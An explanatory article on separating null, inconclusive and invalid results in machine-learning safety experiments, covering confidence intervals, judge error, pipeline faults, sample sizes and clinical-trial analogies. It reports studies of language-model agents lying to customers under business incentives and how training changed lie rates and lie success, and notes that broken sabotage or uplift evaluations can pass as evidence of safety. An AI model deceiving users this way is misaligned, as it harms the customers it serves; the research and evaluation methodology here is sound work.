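# Separating null results from failed experiments in machine learning safety research

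## How an experiment can find nothing

Experiments in machine learning safety usually compare a model's behaviour under two conditions. Researchers might test whether a new training method makes a model lie less often, or whether access to a chatbot helps a novice with a dangerous laboratory task. Quite often the results are about the same under both conditions, which scientists call a null or negative result. The effect may not exist, but a study that is too small to detect it or has a software fault can produce the same result. "No detected effect" is a more careful name for a measured difference that cannot be distinguished from zero, whatever the cause.

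### An honesty-training experiment

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) contains an experiment of this kind. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, a language model plays a customer-service agent. Company policy entitles the customer to something, such as a refund to the original card. The model's private instructions include a warning that granting it will count against the agent's record, but they don't mention lying. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the same model, with no customer present, what this customer is entitled to under the policy. They score only the conversations where it answered correctly, which makes them less likely to mistake ignorance for lying. A second model, GPT-5.1, acts as the judge, reading each transcript and flagging false claims.

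The team then tried to train a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to stop lying. One version used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred response more likely. The preferences came from the judge's lie labels. The model lied in 47% of the scored conversations before this training and 46% afterwards.

The simplest reading is that this training does nothing to lying, but several other explanations fit a one-point change.

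Chance could have hidden a real effect. A model's answers vary from run to run. When the team measured the untrained model twice on the same cases, they got 51% one time and 47% the other. The team's uncertainty range for the DPO result runs from a ten-point fall in lying to a seven-point rise. In the same study, supervised fine-tuning on dialogues in which the customer got the right outcome cut lying by 11 points, and DPO could have worked nearly as well and still produced this result.

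The training may also have been too weak. The researchers did not tune the learning rate or the size of the trainable component against the benchmark, and they warn that their null effects hold only for the training regime they tried. However, DPO with the same settings and a different reward made the model's lies much less likely to succeed in conversations without the business incentive, so the training was strong enough to change the model's behavior, at least with that reward.

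Errors by the judge can also shrink or hide a real change. If the judge flags a share *s* of real lies and a share *f* of honest conversations, and the model's true lie rate is *p*, the measured rate is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), or *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*. The measured change from before training to after it is therefore (*s* − *f*) times the true change. A judge that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest conversations turns a ten-point fall into a seven-point fall. If *s* equals *f*, the measured change is zero however much the true rate changed. GPT-5.1 agreed with human labels 92.8% of the time in the team's validation, so the shrinkage here was probably mild. An alternative judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes returned malformed output, and the software scored those conversations as containing no lie. If every output had been malformed, both measured lie rates would have been zero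 and the experiment would have appeared to find no effect.

An experiment that measures only how often a model lies can also miss a change in how often its lies succeed. When the team fine-tuned the model on dialogues that the judge had graded as honest, the lie rate under the business incentive barely changed (47% to 45%), but in conversations without that incentive, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 76%. Fine-tuning on dialogues graded as deceptive had almost the same effect on the success rate.

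An experiment can also find nothing because the model has no room to improve. GPT-5.5 told no scored lies under the same incentive, so honesty training could not have lowered its rate. Llama's rate was 47%, which rules out this explanation here, but a model's baseline rate is worth checking before running a comparison.

### The statistical vocabulary

The honesty training is the treatment, and the untrained model is the control, the baseline for comparison. The effect size is the difference between them, here minus one percentage point. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero. A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers reject the null hypothesis when this probability falls below the significance level, a threshold they chose beforehand, usually 5%.

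A significance test can detect an effect that does not exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). The usual significance level limits false positives to about one in twenty tests of effects that do not exist. It does not limit the rate of false negatives, which depends on the size of the effect and the amount of data. Researchers estimate that rate with power calculations.

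A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" because it gives the range of true effects that remain reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. KnownLieBench computed its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random resamples of whole conversations, recalculating the difference each time, and looking at the spread. For DPO the interval was −10 to +7. Zero lies inside it, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis, but −8 lies inside it too. The observed fall of one point fits a true fall of two points about as well as it fits no fall, so the data give no reason to prefer zero to nearby values.

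The number of comparisons matters as well. The study reports 14 comparisons of lie rates before and after training, and only one has an interval that excludes zero. That comparison shows an 11-point fall from supervised fine-tuning, with an interval from −18 to −3. If no training method had worked and the 14 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. But the 11-point fall is stronger than a borderline result. It is roughly 2.9 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation in an estimate), and chance would produce a gap that large in at least one of 14 tests only about 6% of the time. The fall is decent evidence, though weaker than if the team had run only that test.

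Many published evaluations skip this step. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the model with the higher figure better. In a reanalysis of nine models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the 36 possible pairings.

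Reported uncertainty can be wrong. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), work by Messing found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A reported interval of plus or minus 5 points should then be between plus or minus 8 and 12.5. People usually worry about the false positives this error creates, but it does comparable damage to null results. An interval that is too narrow around zero makes a study seem to have ruled out effects that it could not have detected.

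### The pipeline

All of these calculations assume the raw scores are correct. In a language-model experiment, those scores come from a long chain of software called the pipeline, which includes the data, prompts, model calls, scoring and analysis. *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running such experiments, divides a task into a dataset of prompts with target answers, a "solver" that gets a response from the model, and a "scorer" that grades it. The solver may be a single call to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns.

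A fault at any of these stages can be mistaken for a fact about the model. One scorer in the Inspect tutorial grades mathematics problems. It searches the response for a line giving the answer in a set format and marks the response incorrect if it finds none. That rule is reasonable when following the format is part of the task, but it can mislead when the experiment is meant to measure what the model can do, because a model that solved every problem but laid out its answers differently would score zero. Another example in the tutorial asks an agent to find a hidden string of text in an isolated computer system. An agent whose command line failed to start would get the same score, zero, as an agent with no hacking skill.

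### Why a mistaken null is costly in safety research

Researchers who propose a new method generally want to see an effect, so when none appears they look for a bug. Safety evaluations often reverse this incentive. An uplift study measures how much an AI system improves people's performance at a dangerous task, and the system's developer hopes the result is "no uplift". Developers also hope for "no sabotage" and "cannot do the task" in other evaluations. A broken test tends to give these same results, since an agent without working tools can't sabotage anything. A faulty experiment can therefore pass for evidence of safety, and the people reading it have little reason to look further.

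People can take too much reassurance from even a sound experiment. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* also covers training in the opposite direction, with rewards that favoured the company over the customer. Its summary correctly states that no such reward raised lying "beyond noise". But in the largest case, the lie rate rose from 47% to 55%, and the interval for the change ran from −1 to +15 percentage points. A company that read this as proof that commercial training is harmless would overlook a possible rise of 15 points, or about a third more lies than before. The researchers caution against that reading because they trained small add-on components on modest amounts of data, and other training regimes might well increase lying.

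Mistakes about protective methods do a different kind of harm, because they can lead a team to abandon a method that works. Suppose a team with the budget for a single experiment had picked DPO with the judge's labels, seen the rate go from 47% to 46%, and concluded that honesty training does not work on this model. The team would have given up one experiment before the version that cut lying by 11 points. Such an error is hard to notice later because nobody is hurt when the decision is made.

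Evaluators have few settled standards. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, opened a draft guide for public comment. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

### How machine learning treats negative results

Machine learning has its own definition of a negative result. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, take the field's usual null hypothesis to be that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A result is negative when researchers cannot reject that hypothesis. The definition covers new methods that fail to beat the state of the art and established methods that perform worse than expected. It suits a field that competes on benchmarks but fits safety evaluation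 less well, because there a null result is often welcome and no method is being tested to see whether it beats others.

Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers judge scientific worth by predictive performance, so researchers abandon ideas that do not improve performance and others repeat the same failures. This is a form of publication bias, in which positive findings are published more often than negative ones. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects figures from several fields. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations of fluid flow. They found that 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and that 79% of those claims rested on weak baselines. In psychology, Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary papers with Registered Reports, which a journal commits to publishing before anyone knows the results. Positive findings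 made up 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of that 52-point gap may come from researchers choosing Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

Missing null results distort what later readers believe, and those readers now include AI systems that search the literature and propose experiments. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or hold up on replication. If papers present 92% as successful, the estimated gap is about 56 percentage points, which implies that only about 36% hold up. This estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. *Reproducibility* (2025) raises the concern that governance experts get a poor view of AI's limitations when researchers seldom publish negative results.

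Publishing negative results has become somewhat easier since Karl and colleagues called for conference tracks that encourage them. In April 2026, NeurIPS (2026), one of the field's main conferences, announced "Negative Results" as a type of contribution that authors could select for its main track. The bar is high, because the reviewing guidelines require more than an observation that "some experiment did not turn out as expected or hoped", and the finding must also contradict a popular belief. Of the two model papers that the conference lists, one proves that several fairness criteria cannot all hold at once, and the other argues that classical theory cannot explain why neural networks generalize. Neither is a null result in the statistical sense. A careful but unsurprising finding that some honesty training has no effect would have trouble qualifying.

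Workshops are more open to negative results. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, in its seventh edition in 2026, accepts papers of up to four pages and explicitly welcomes demonstrations of faults in data pipelines and evaluation metrics. ICBINB, the group behind the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshops, asked for negative results on aligning and evaluating language models for its April 2026 meeting.

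### Unpublished nulls and nulls that were never results

These reforms address sound studies that nobody gets to read, but they do little about null results that should never have counted as results. Karl and colleagues define a negative result as any failure to reject the null hypothesis, whatever the reason, so a run that found no effect because it loaded the wrong model file would count as one.

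Karl and colleagues consider the objection that negative results may come from poor tuning or faulty code. They reply that bad experiments affect positive results too, and that reviewers should demand careful protocols for both. That is fair, but negative results are at greater risk because a random fault is more likely to destroy an effect than to create one. Some faults do inflate results, such as test questions leaking into the training data. Karl and colleagues also note that people often associate negative results with implementation errors, and they consider open, readable code even more important for papers that report such results.

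*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) reports tests of a deepfake detector with extra components called frequency streams. The design at first appeared to perform worse than its rivals, but the deficit disappeared when the researchers changed the training recipe. Once they had matched the recipe across designs, the frequency streams still brought no detectable gain. Only this second negative finding survived a fair comparison. If the team had stopped early and published the first, it would have reported an artifact of the training recipe as a weakness of the design.

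Lee proposes sorting failures before anyone publishes or reuses them. Lee suspects that unsorted failure data could make an AI system's predictions worse, though nobody has tested this yet. The classification separates flawed studies from sound studies that found nothing, and has another class for cases where a reader cannot tell whether the effect was absent or the execution was inadequate. The change from 47% to 46% would belong in that class if it had been reported without its interval and the checks on its judge.

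## Null, inconclusive and invalid results

A run that detects no effect can be an informative null, an inconclusive result or an invalid run. It is invalid if the treatment, the measurement or the software did not work as intended, in which case its result provides no information about the hypothesis. A valid run is an informative null if its confidence interval excludes every effect at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest effect that would change a decision. It is inconclusive if the interval still contains an effect that large.

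In the honesty-training experiment, the interval for the change in lying ran from a 10-point fall to a 7-point rise. A company that would adopt the training only if lying fell by 12 points or more could call this an informative null, because the interval excludes a fall that large. The same result is inconclusive for a company that would adopt the training for a 5-point fall. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the data, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a threshold just outside it.

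Both companies care only about falls, so only one end of the interval matters to them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines harm in a similar one-sided way. The researchers trained small models using automatic tests that sometimes pass wrong answers, and compared them with models trained on stricter tests. Before collecting any pilot data, they set the margin for a loss of ability on new tasks at 1.5 percentage points. The upper limit of their interval for the loss fell below that margin. They claim this bound only for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps.

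### The decision table

Researchers can reach a verdict by asking three questions in a fixed order and stopping at the first "no".

| Did the pipeline work? | Was there enough usable data? | Does the interval exclude the smallest effect of interest? | Verdict | What researchers may write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Invalid run | "The run failed for this reason. We draw no conclusion about the effect." |
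| Yes | No | – | Inconclusive result | "We obtained 40 usable observations out of a planned 200. We do not interpret the difference." |
| Yes | Yes | No | Inconclusive result | "We detected no effect, but the data are compatible with a fall of up to 10 points." |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Informative null | "We detected no effect, and the data exclude a fall of 12 points or more under these conditions." |

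None of the rows allows researchers to write that the treatment has no effect.

Checking the pipeline before the confidence interval matters because a broken pipeline can produce a precise zero. If a faulty scorer gives every response zero, every bootstrap resample shows a difference of zero and the interval has no width. A researcher who looked at the interval first would mistake a failed experiment for a precise null result. Too little data can cause the same mistake. If only five conversations per condition remain and none contains a lie, the bootstrap interval again has no width, but a model that lies in 40% of conversations would produce five honest ones in a row about 8% of the time.

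A complete set of results does not show that the pipeline worked. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) describes an experiment that ran to the end, with a p-value and a breakdown by class, while an explicit halt was in force. The researchers were relying on a verification step that could not establish what they needed it to. They permanently withdrew the result and rebuilt the experiment on an independent population. The new experiment gave a positive result, but they did not reinstate the old one.

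It is safer for researchers to answer the questions about the pipeline and the data before they look at the main comparison. In *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials*, Axford, Berry and colleagues (2020) list seven common responses to disappointing trials, including criticising the trial's methods and complaining that staff delivered the programme badly. Either criticism may be correct, but Axford and colleagues call it disingenuous to identify problems with the methods only after the results are in.

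### Wording the verdict

Some recent papers word their nulls much as the table recommends. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence, estimated one difference at 0.00037, with an interval from −0.0023 to 0.0031. Its results table lists the status as "Not detected; excludes differences larger than 0.0031 in magnitude" and adds that the interval lies within the preregistered bound of ±0.0046.

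*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorts each tested comparison into "separable", "equivalent" or "undetermined". Two conditions count as equivalent only if a 90% interval for their difference lies entirely inside a margin. This is the usual equivalence test, which uses a 90% interval because it allows a 5% error rate at each end. The researchers used a margin of 0.20 and later added a stricter one of 0.15. They reported a comparison as undetermined if its verdict differed between the two margins.

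Researchers who never chose a smallest effect of interest can still report which effect sizes their data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for several preregistered nulls. One replication had 33 observations, an estimate of −0.08 standard deviations and an interval from −0.49 to +0.33. It would pass an equivalence test only with a margin of at least ±0.43. The researchers judged that margin larger than any defensible smallest effect of interest, so they called the result inconclusive.

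### "Failed trial" and other unsettled terms

Medicine has no agreed vocabulary for these distinctions. In *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19*, Lexchin, Graham and colleagues (2020) asked three drug regulators whether they use the term "failed trial" and how they define it. Health Canada defined a failed study as one that misses statistical significance on its primary endpoint, the main outcome of the trial. This definition covers informative nulls, inconclusive results and invalid runs alike.

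The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no formal definition of a "failed" trial. It said that people widely use the term for a trial that did not show the intended effect, but called it ambiguous. Such a trial might have missed an effect that was probably there, or it might have shown that the effect was absent. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does not officially use the term. In its view, an adequate trial of a drug that turns out not to work has not failed, because it generates important information. It added that a trial can meet its endpoints and still have design flaws that prevent regulators from weighing benefit against risk.

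According to Lexchin and colleagues, "failed trial" usually means, more narrowly, one that did not show efficacy because it lacked assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. A regulator can discount a trial it considers failed in this sense, but may refuse to approve the drug if it considers the trial negative.

Definitions of "null" and "inconclusive" also vary. In *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery*, López-Cano and Garcia-Alamino (2026) say that a null result usually means a study found no statistically significant difference, while an inconclusive result means the evidence is too imprecise to show whether an important difference exists. One study can be both. In *Beyond the P Value*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) reserve "true negative" for well-designed trials with adequate power, and say that inconclusive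 trials typically show a trend toward benefit without reaching significance. That description fits some imprecise trials poorly, because a tiny trial with an estimated effect of exactly zero shows no trend but still can't rule out an important difference.

The lung-cancer trial KEYNOTE-598 shows how much the definition matters. It tested adding a second immunotherapy drug, ipilimumab, to pembrolizumab. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in the two groups, was 1.08, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.37. Li and colleagues classify the trial as a true negative. The interval excludes a 20% reduction in the death rate, so the trial is an informative null on whether the extra drug helps that much. It is inconclusive on whether the drug increases the death rate, because the interval also includes a 37% increase.

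Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, avoids some of this confusion by requiring reviewers to report estimates and confidence intervals. In its mandatory standard, Cochrane tells them not to divide results into "statistically significant" and "statistically non-significant", and warns that authors often treat a lack of evidence for an effect as proof that there is none.

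### How often trials produce informative nulls

Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, classified 85 main comparisons from 51 trials funded by the UK's Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme. They checked whether each comparison's 95% interval contained the difference that the trial's designers had used to choose the sample size, which they took as the smallest important difference. A comparison was a true negative if its interval excluded an important difference in both directions, and "truly inconclusive" if its interval excluded it in neither. Dent and Raftery compared their results with Djulbegovic and colleagues' earlier analysis of US National Cancer Institute (NCI) trials.

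| Result | UK HTA (85 comparisons) | US NCI (654 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, favours new treatment | 19% | 27% |
| Significant, favours control | 5% | 7% |
| True negative | 22% | 2% |
| Truly inconclusive | 24% | 33% |
| Inconclusive, favours new treatment | 18% | 13% |
| Inconclusive, favours control | 13% | 18% |

Among comparisons that were not statistically significant, 19 of 65 in the UK trials (29%) and 12 of 433 in the US cancer trials (3%) were true negatives, meaning results that justified concluding the treatments were about equal.

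The results from the two countries differ partly because the analyses used different thresholds. The US analysis treated any relative change of 20% as important, while Dent and Raftery usually took the threshold from each trial. *Clinical significance in pediatric oncology randomized controlled treatment trials* compared the confidence intervals of childhood cancer trials with the smallest clinically important difference and judged 35 of 47 non-significant comparisons "definitely not" clinically significant. Recruitment shortfalls were common but do not explain the inconclusive results on their own. Twelve of the 20 truly inconclusive UK comparisons came from trials that missed their planned sample size, but trials in the other categories missed theirs about as often.

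Some results in the "inconclusive" rows would be informative for a one-sided question. One UK trial compared short-term counselling for depression with care from a general practitioner alone. Counselled patients scored 1.18 points worse on a depression scale, with an interval from 1.56 points better to 3.92 points worse. The smallest important difference was 3.5 points. Dent and Raftery classify this result as inconclusive in favour of the control because the interval includes an important harm. But the interval excludes an important benefit, and a health service deciding whether to pay for counselling would want to know that.

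### How much a null is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a null result counts against an effect. It is the probability of a null result if the effect is absent, divided by the probability of a null result if the effect is present. A ratio of 4 multiplies the odds that the effect is absent by four, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Let *v* be the probability that the run was valid, *p* its power (the probability that a valid run detects an effect of a stated size) and *a* the significance level. Assume that a broken run always shows nothing. If the effect is absent, researchers see nothing when the run is valid and avoids a false positive, which has probability *v*(1 − *a*), or when the run is broken, which has probability 1 − *v*. If the effect is present, they see nothing when a valid run misses it, with probability *v*(1 − *p*), or when the run is broken. The likelihood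 ratio for "absent" over "present" is therefore

[*v*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *v*)] / [*v*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *v*)],

which simplifies to (1 − *va*) / (1 − *vp*). With *a* at 0.05, it takes these values:

| Probability that the run was valid (*v*) | Power (*p*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the effect is absent, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.75 | 83% |
| 0.97 | 0.80 | 4.2 | 81% |
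| 0.70 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 60% |

In the simplified formula, a risk of breakage acts like a loss of power. A study with 80% power and a 30% chance of being broken has an effective power of 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. Collecting more data cannot make up for this. With *v* at 0.7, even a study large enough to have 100% power would have a ratio of only 3.2. Checking the software until *v* reaches 0.97 raises the ratio to 4.2 with the original sample. One way to raise *v* is to include a positive control, a condition in which researchers already know the effect is present.

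A null result should also make researchers less confident that the run was valid, because broken runs produce nulls more often than valid ones do. If they start with even odds that the effect exists and a 70% chance that the run is valid, a null at 80% power lowers that 70% to 57%.

Depression trials provide a real value for the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of a null result when the treatment works. The FDA told Lexchin and colleagues that about half of the trials of effective antidepressants do not show that the drugs work. If an ineffective drug gives a null 95% of the time, one null has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or about 1.9, in favor of the drug being ineffective. This is weak evidence, consistent with the FDA's policy that a negative trial does not generally undermine positive ones, though a large number of negative trials could.

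A null is weakest as evidence if broken runs always show nothing, as the formula assumes. Faults can also create effects, as when a leaky test suite passes wrong answers. If half of all broken runs showed a false effect, the ratio at *v* = 0.7 and 80% power would rise from 2.2 to 2.8, because a null would be a slightly better sign that the run was sound. False positives would also become more common. The formula also assumes that a run is equally likely to break whether or not the effect exists, and that it either works or fails completely. A judge that misses some lies fails only partly, making a real effect look smaller and so lowering *p*.

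The formula also ignores the estimate, so it gives the same answer for a result that barely missed significance as for one centred on zero. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* reanalysed 130 negative trials, in which 113 outcomes were ratios such as hazard ratios. For 23 of those outcomes, the probability that the treatment was better than the control exceeded 90%, and for 20 it did so even under a heavily sceptical starting assumption. When the interval is available, it is a better guide than non-significance alone.

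### Sorting failures one trial at a time

The decision table gives one verdict for a whole run, but a run usually contains many trials, and some can fail while others succeed. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) classifies each failed trial separately. In the study, an AI agent is given observations from a simulated world and asked for the law that produced them. Some worlds follow familiar physics, while others have a slightly different law, such as gravity that weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2.

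Chauhan separates three kinds of failure:

- A scientific failure is a complete, readable law that fails the tests of its predictions or its mechanism.
- A representation failure is a complete answer that the scoring software cannot convert into a form it can run.
- An infrastructure failure is a trial that ends before any answer exists, for instance because the connection to the model broke.

Only scientific failures count as evidence about the agent's reasoning. Other failures stay visible in the results because they are relevant to the reliability of the whole system. The rules allow a rerun after an infrastructure failure if no completed answer exists, but never because an answer was wrong.

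Chauhan planned 60 trials, but only 23 had started at submission. One ended in an infrastructure failure, and the software could not read two of the remaining 22 answers. Only two graded trials used familiar worlds, so Chauhan reports no test of whether agents do worse when the law is unfamiliar. That comparison belongs in the table's row for too little usable data.

Not every figure separates the unreadable answers from failures. The agents' laws passed the prediction test in 8 of 20 trials in altered worlds, or 40%, but this rate counts the two unreadable answers as failures. Without them, the rate is 8 of 18, or 44%.

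### Partly broken runs

A fault may affect only one group of tasks. In Chauhan's "Conservation" tasks, agents repeatedly found a simple conserved quantity that the designers had not intended, so the tasks did not test what they were meant to. Chauhan keeps these trials in the overall count but draws no conclusions from them about how agents handle unfamiliar laws.

When a fault destroys only a few outcomes, researchers can work out how much the missing data could matter. *The Organization of Inference* (2026), a study of AI agents on programming tasks, lost one of 720 outcomes. The researchers analysed the data twice, counting the missing outcome first as a success and then as a failure, and the estimated effect changed by 0.42 percentage points. If both analyses lead to the same conclusion, the fault is harmless. With hundreds of missing outcomes, the two estimates would differ widely and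 the result would be inconclusive.

Sometimes a treatment reaches only some of the people assigned to it. In PORT-C, a trial of radiotherapy after lung-cancer surgery, 23.9% of patients refused the radiotherapy, and the trial found no significant benefit. That result is a fair test of offering radiotherapy, but the refusals make it a poor test of receiving it. A later analysis of patients who followed the protocol found that 42.8% of those given radiotherapy were alive and free of disease after three years, compared with 30.6% of those not given it. Li and colleagues cite this as an example of poor adherence hiding a real effect, but patients who accept radiotherapy may be healthier than those who refuse it. Axford and colleagues recommend comparing people who complied with people in the control group who would have complied.

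A stage of a study can fail a validity check for reasons that have little to do with its data. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, tested whether two language models turn a theory into more similar programs when it is presented as explicit instructions. The study used validity gates, which are checks that must pass before anyone interprets the main result. One of its two stages passed 12 of 13 gates but failed the one that required every run to succeed on the first attempt. Three runs had timed out during a check of stored timestamp files, before the software read any sample-specific input. The software labelled the stage "INVALID", but all 320 samples were complete and every check on the data passed. Panossian kept the stage and reported its hypothesis as "not supported".

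That decision seems right, but Panossian had to defend it after the gate had failed. A gate limited to faults that could change the data would have avoided this. "Not supported" is also a weaker verdict than "informative null", because missing any one of 27 criteria in either of two analyses would have produced it.

### Refusals and crashes

A refusal is a response, so the pipeline may have worked perfectly, but whether the trial is valid depends on the research question. Suppose researchers give a model 100 hacking tasks, and it refuses 90 and solves 4 of the other 10. If they want to know how often the model as released completes such tasks, all 100 trials are valid and the answer is 4%. If they want to know what the model is able to do, the 90 refused trials are invalid because they don't show whether it could have completed those tasks. The other 10 trials give a success rate of 40%,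 with an interval from about 17% to 69%, and the tasks the model attempted may not be representative. If it could have completed none of the refused tasks, its success rate on the full set would be 4%, and if it could have completed all of them, 94%. The result is therefore inconclusive about ability, and a report that gave 4% as a measure of ability would offer unjustified reassurance.

Benchmarks differ on whether a crash counts as a failure or an invalid measurement. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether language models can operate particle-physics software, treats server errors and timeouts as invalid and repeats the measurement. If a model completes its call but returns a malformed file, that counts as a failure. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biology data, counts crashes and runs that exceed 100 steps as failures, and describes this as conservative. This rule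 is conservative when the risk is overrating a model's usefulness, but in a test for dangerous abilities it makes a model look safer each time the software crashes.

If a study asks whether an agent is reliable enough to use, a crash is part of the result, and replacing the crashed run with a new one would hide it. The researchers still need to know what crashed, because a fault in the agent's own code counts against the agent, unlike a power cut at the laboratory.

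How a study treats invalid responses can change its conclusions. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tests models on a Chinese system of fortune-telling. Kimi-K3 ranked first and Qwen3.8-Max third when invalid responses counted as wrong. Excluding them moved Qwen3.8-Max to first. The researchers kept the original ranking because the alternative includes only calls that went through.

Researchers can also disagree about whether an answer is unusable or wrong. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), which asks models to select sentences from a text, excluded 3 of 70 runs from scoring instead of counting them as zeros. In two of the three, the model had selected a sentence number that did not exist. That looks more like a model's mistake than a measurement fault, and HEPToolBench's rule would probably have counted it as a failure.

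Many published evaluations lack the detail readers need to make these distinctions. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 102 evaluations of AI agents and found that 79 did not separate agents that failed from agents that ran out of their budget. An agent that ran out might have succeeded with more time, so a low success rate in those evaluations could reflect the limit the researchers set.

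## Power checks and the size of effect a study can rule out

A study can produce an informative null only if it collects enough data to exclude the smallest effect of interest. Researchers can estimate how much data they need before they start, but some ignore the estimate. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two emergency treatments for internal bleeding. The doctors calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. If the difference they cared about was real, they had a 5% chance of a significant result, about the same as if the treatments were identical. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

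Altman and Bland object to calling such trials "negative", because they usually show only an absence of evidence of a difference. For example, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, yet together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The non-significant results long delayed recognition of the main drug's value. Altman and Bland worry most about public health, where officials may cite "no evidence" of harm as a reason to do nothing. Safety evaluators are often in a position to make the same argument.

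### The sample-size formula

Suppose researchers want to compare two proportions, such as the share of conversations in which a model lies before and after training. The number of observations they need in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions the researchers expect in the two groups if the effect is real. The difference between them should be the smallest effect of interest.
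- *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. It is largest when *p* is 50%.
- *z*ₐ is the number of standard errors by which the observed difference must exceed zero to count as significant. It is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 1.645 for a one-sided test.
- *z*ᵦ sets the power. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

The formula follows from how estimates would vary if researchers repeated a study many times. The observed differences would scatter around the true one, with a standard error equal to the square root of the bracketed term divided by *n*. The significance threshold is *z*ₐ standard errors from zero, and for 90% of the observed differences to clear it, the true difference must lie a further 1.28 standard errors (*z*ᵦ) beyond it. The true difference is therefore *z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ standard errors from zero, and solving for *n* gives the formula.

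Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the required sample, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference. In the honesty-training experiment, the model lied in 47% of conversations before training. Detecting a fall to 37% with 80% power and a two-sided test takes about 380 usable scored conversations per condition, and detecting a fall to 42% takes about 1,550. The formula assumes that researchers test the data only once, at the planned end.

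The guesses for *p*₁ and *p*₂ are often wrong. Published studies are a risky basis for these guesses because publication bias favours exaggerated effects. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles in *It must be very hard to publish null results*. Most tests in that field have low power, so nulls should be common, but fewer than 2% of abstracts of statistical papers reported only null findings. A team that plans around published effects will probably recruit too few participants.

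### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Active Site, a research nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks within eight weeks. In the internet-only group, 5 of 76 people did so (6.6%), compared with 4 of 77 in the group with AI (5.2%).

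The team had expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. It planned a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, so *z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ is 2.93 and its square is about 8.56. The variances are 0.153 and 0.241, and the difference between the rates is 0.216. The formula gives 8.56 × 0.393 / 0.0467, or about 72 people per group. The team's figure was 75, which comes from a common variant that uses the average of the two rates to set the significance threshold.

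The plan failed because far fewer people finished than the team expected. The table shows the sample size the same variant needs under other assumptions, and the power of a trial with groups of 76 and 77 people. An odds ratio compares the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), in the two groups.

| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | People per group for 90% power | Power with the actual sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
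| The team's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 | 91% |
| Experts' and forecasters' predictions | 12.0% | 27.0% | 118 | 76% |
| Observed baseline, odds ratio of 3 | 6.6% | 17.4% | 152 | 67% |
| Observed baseline, odds ratio of 2 | 6.6% | 12.3% | 440 | 33% |

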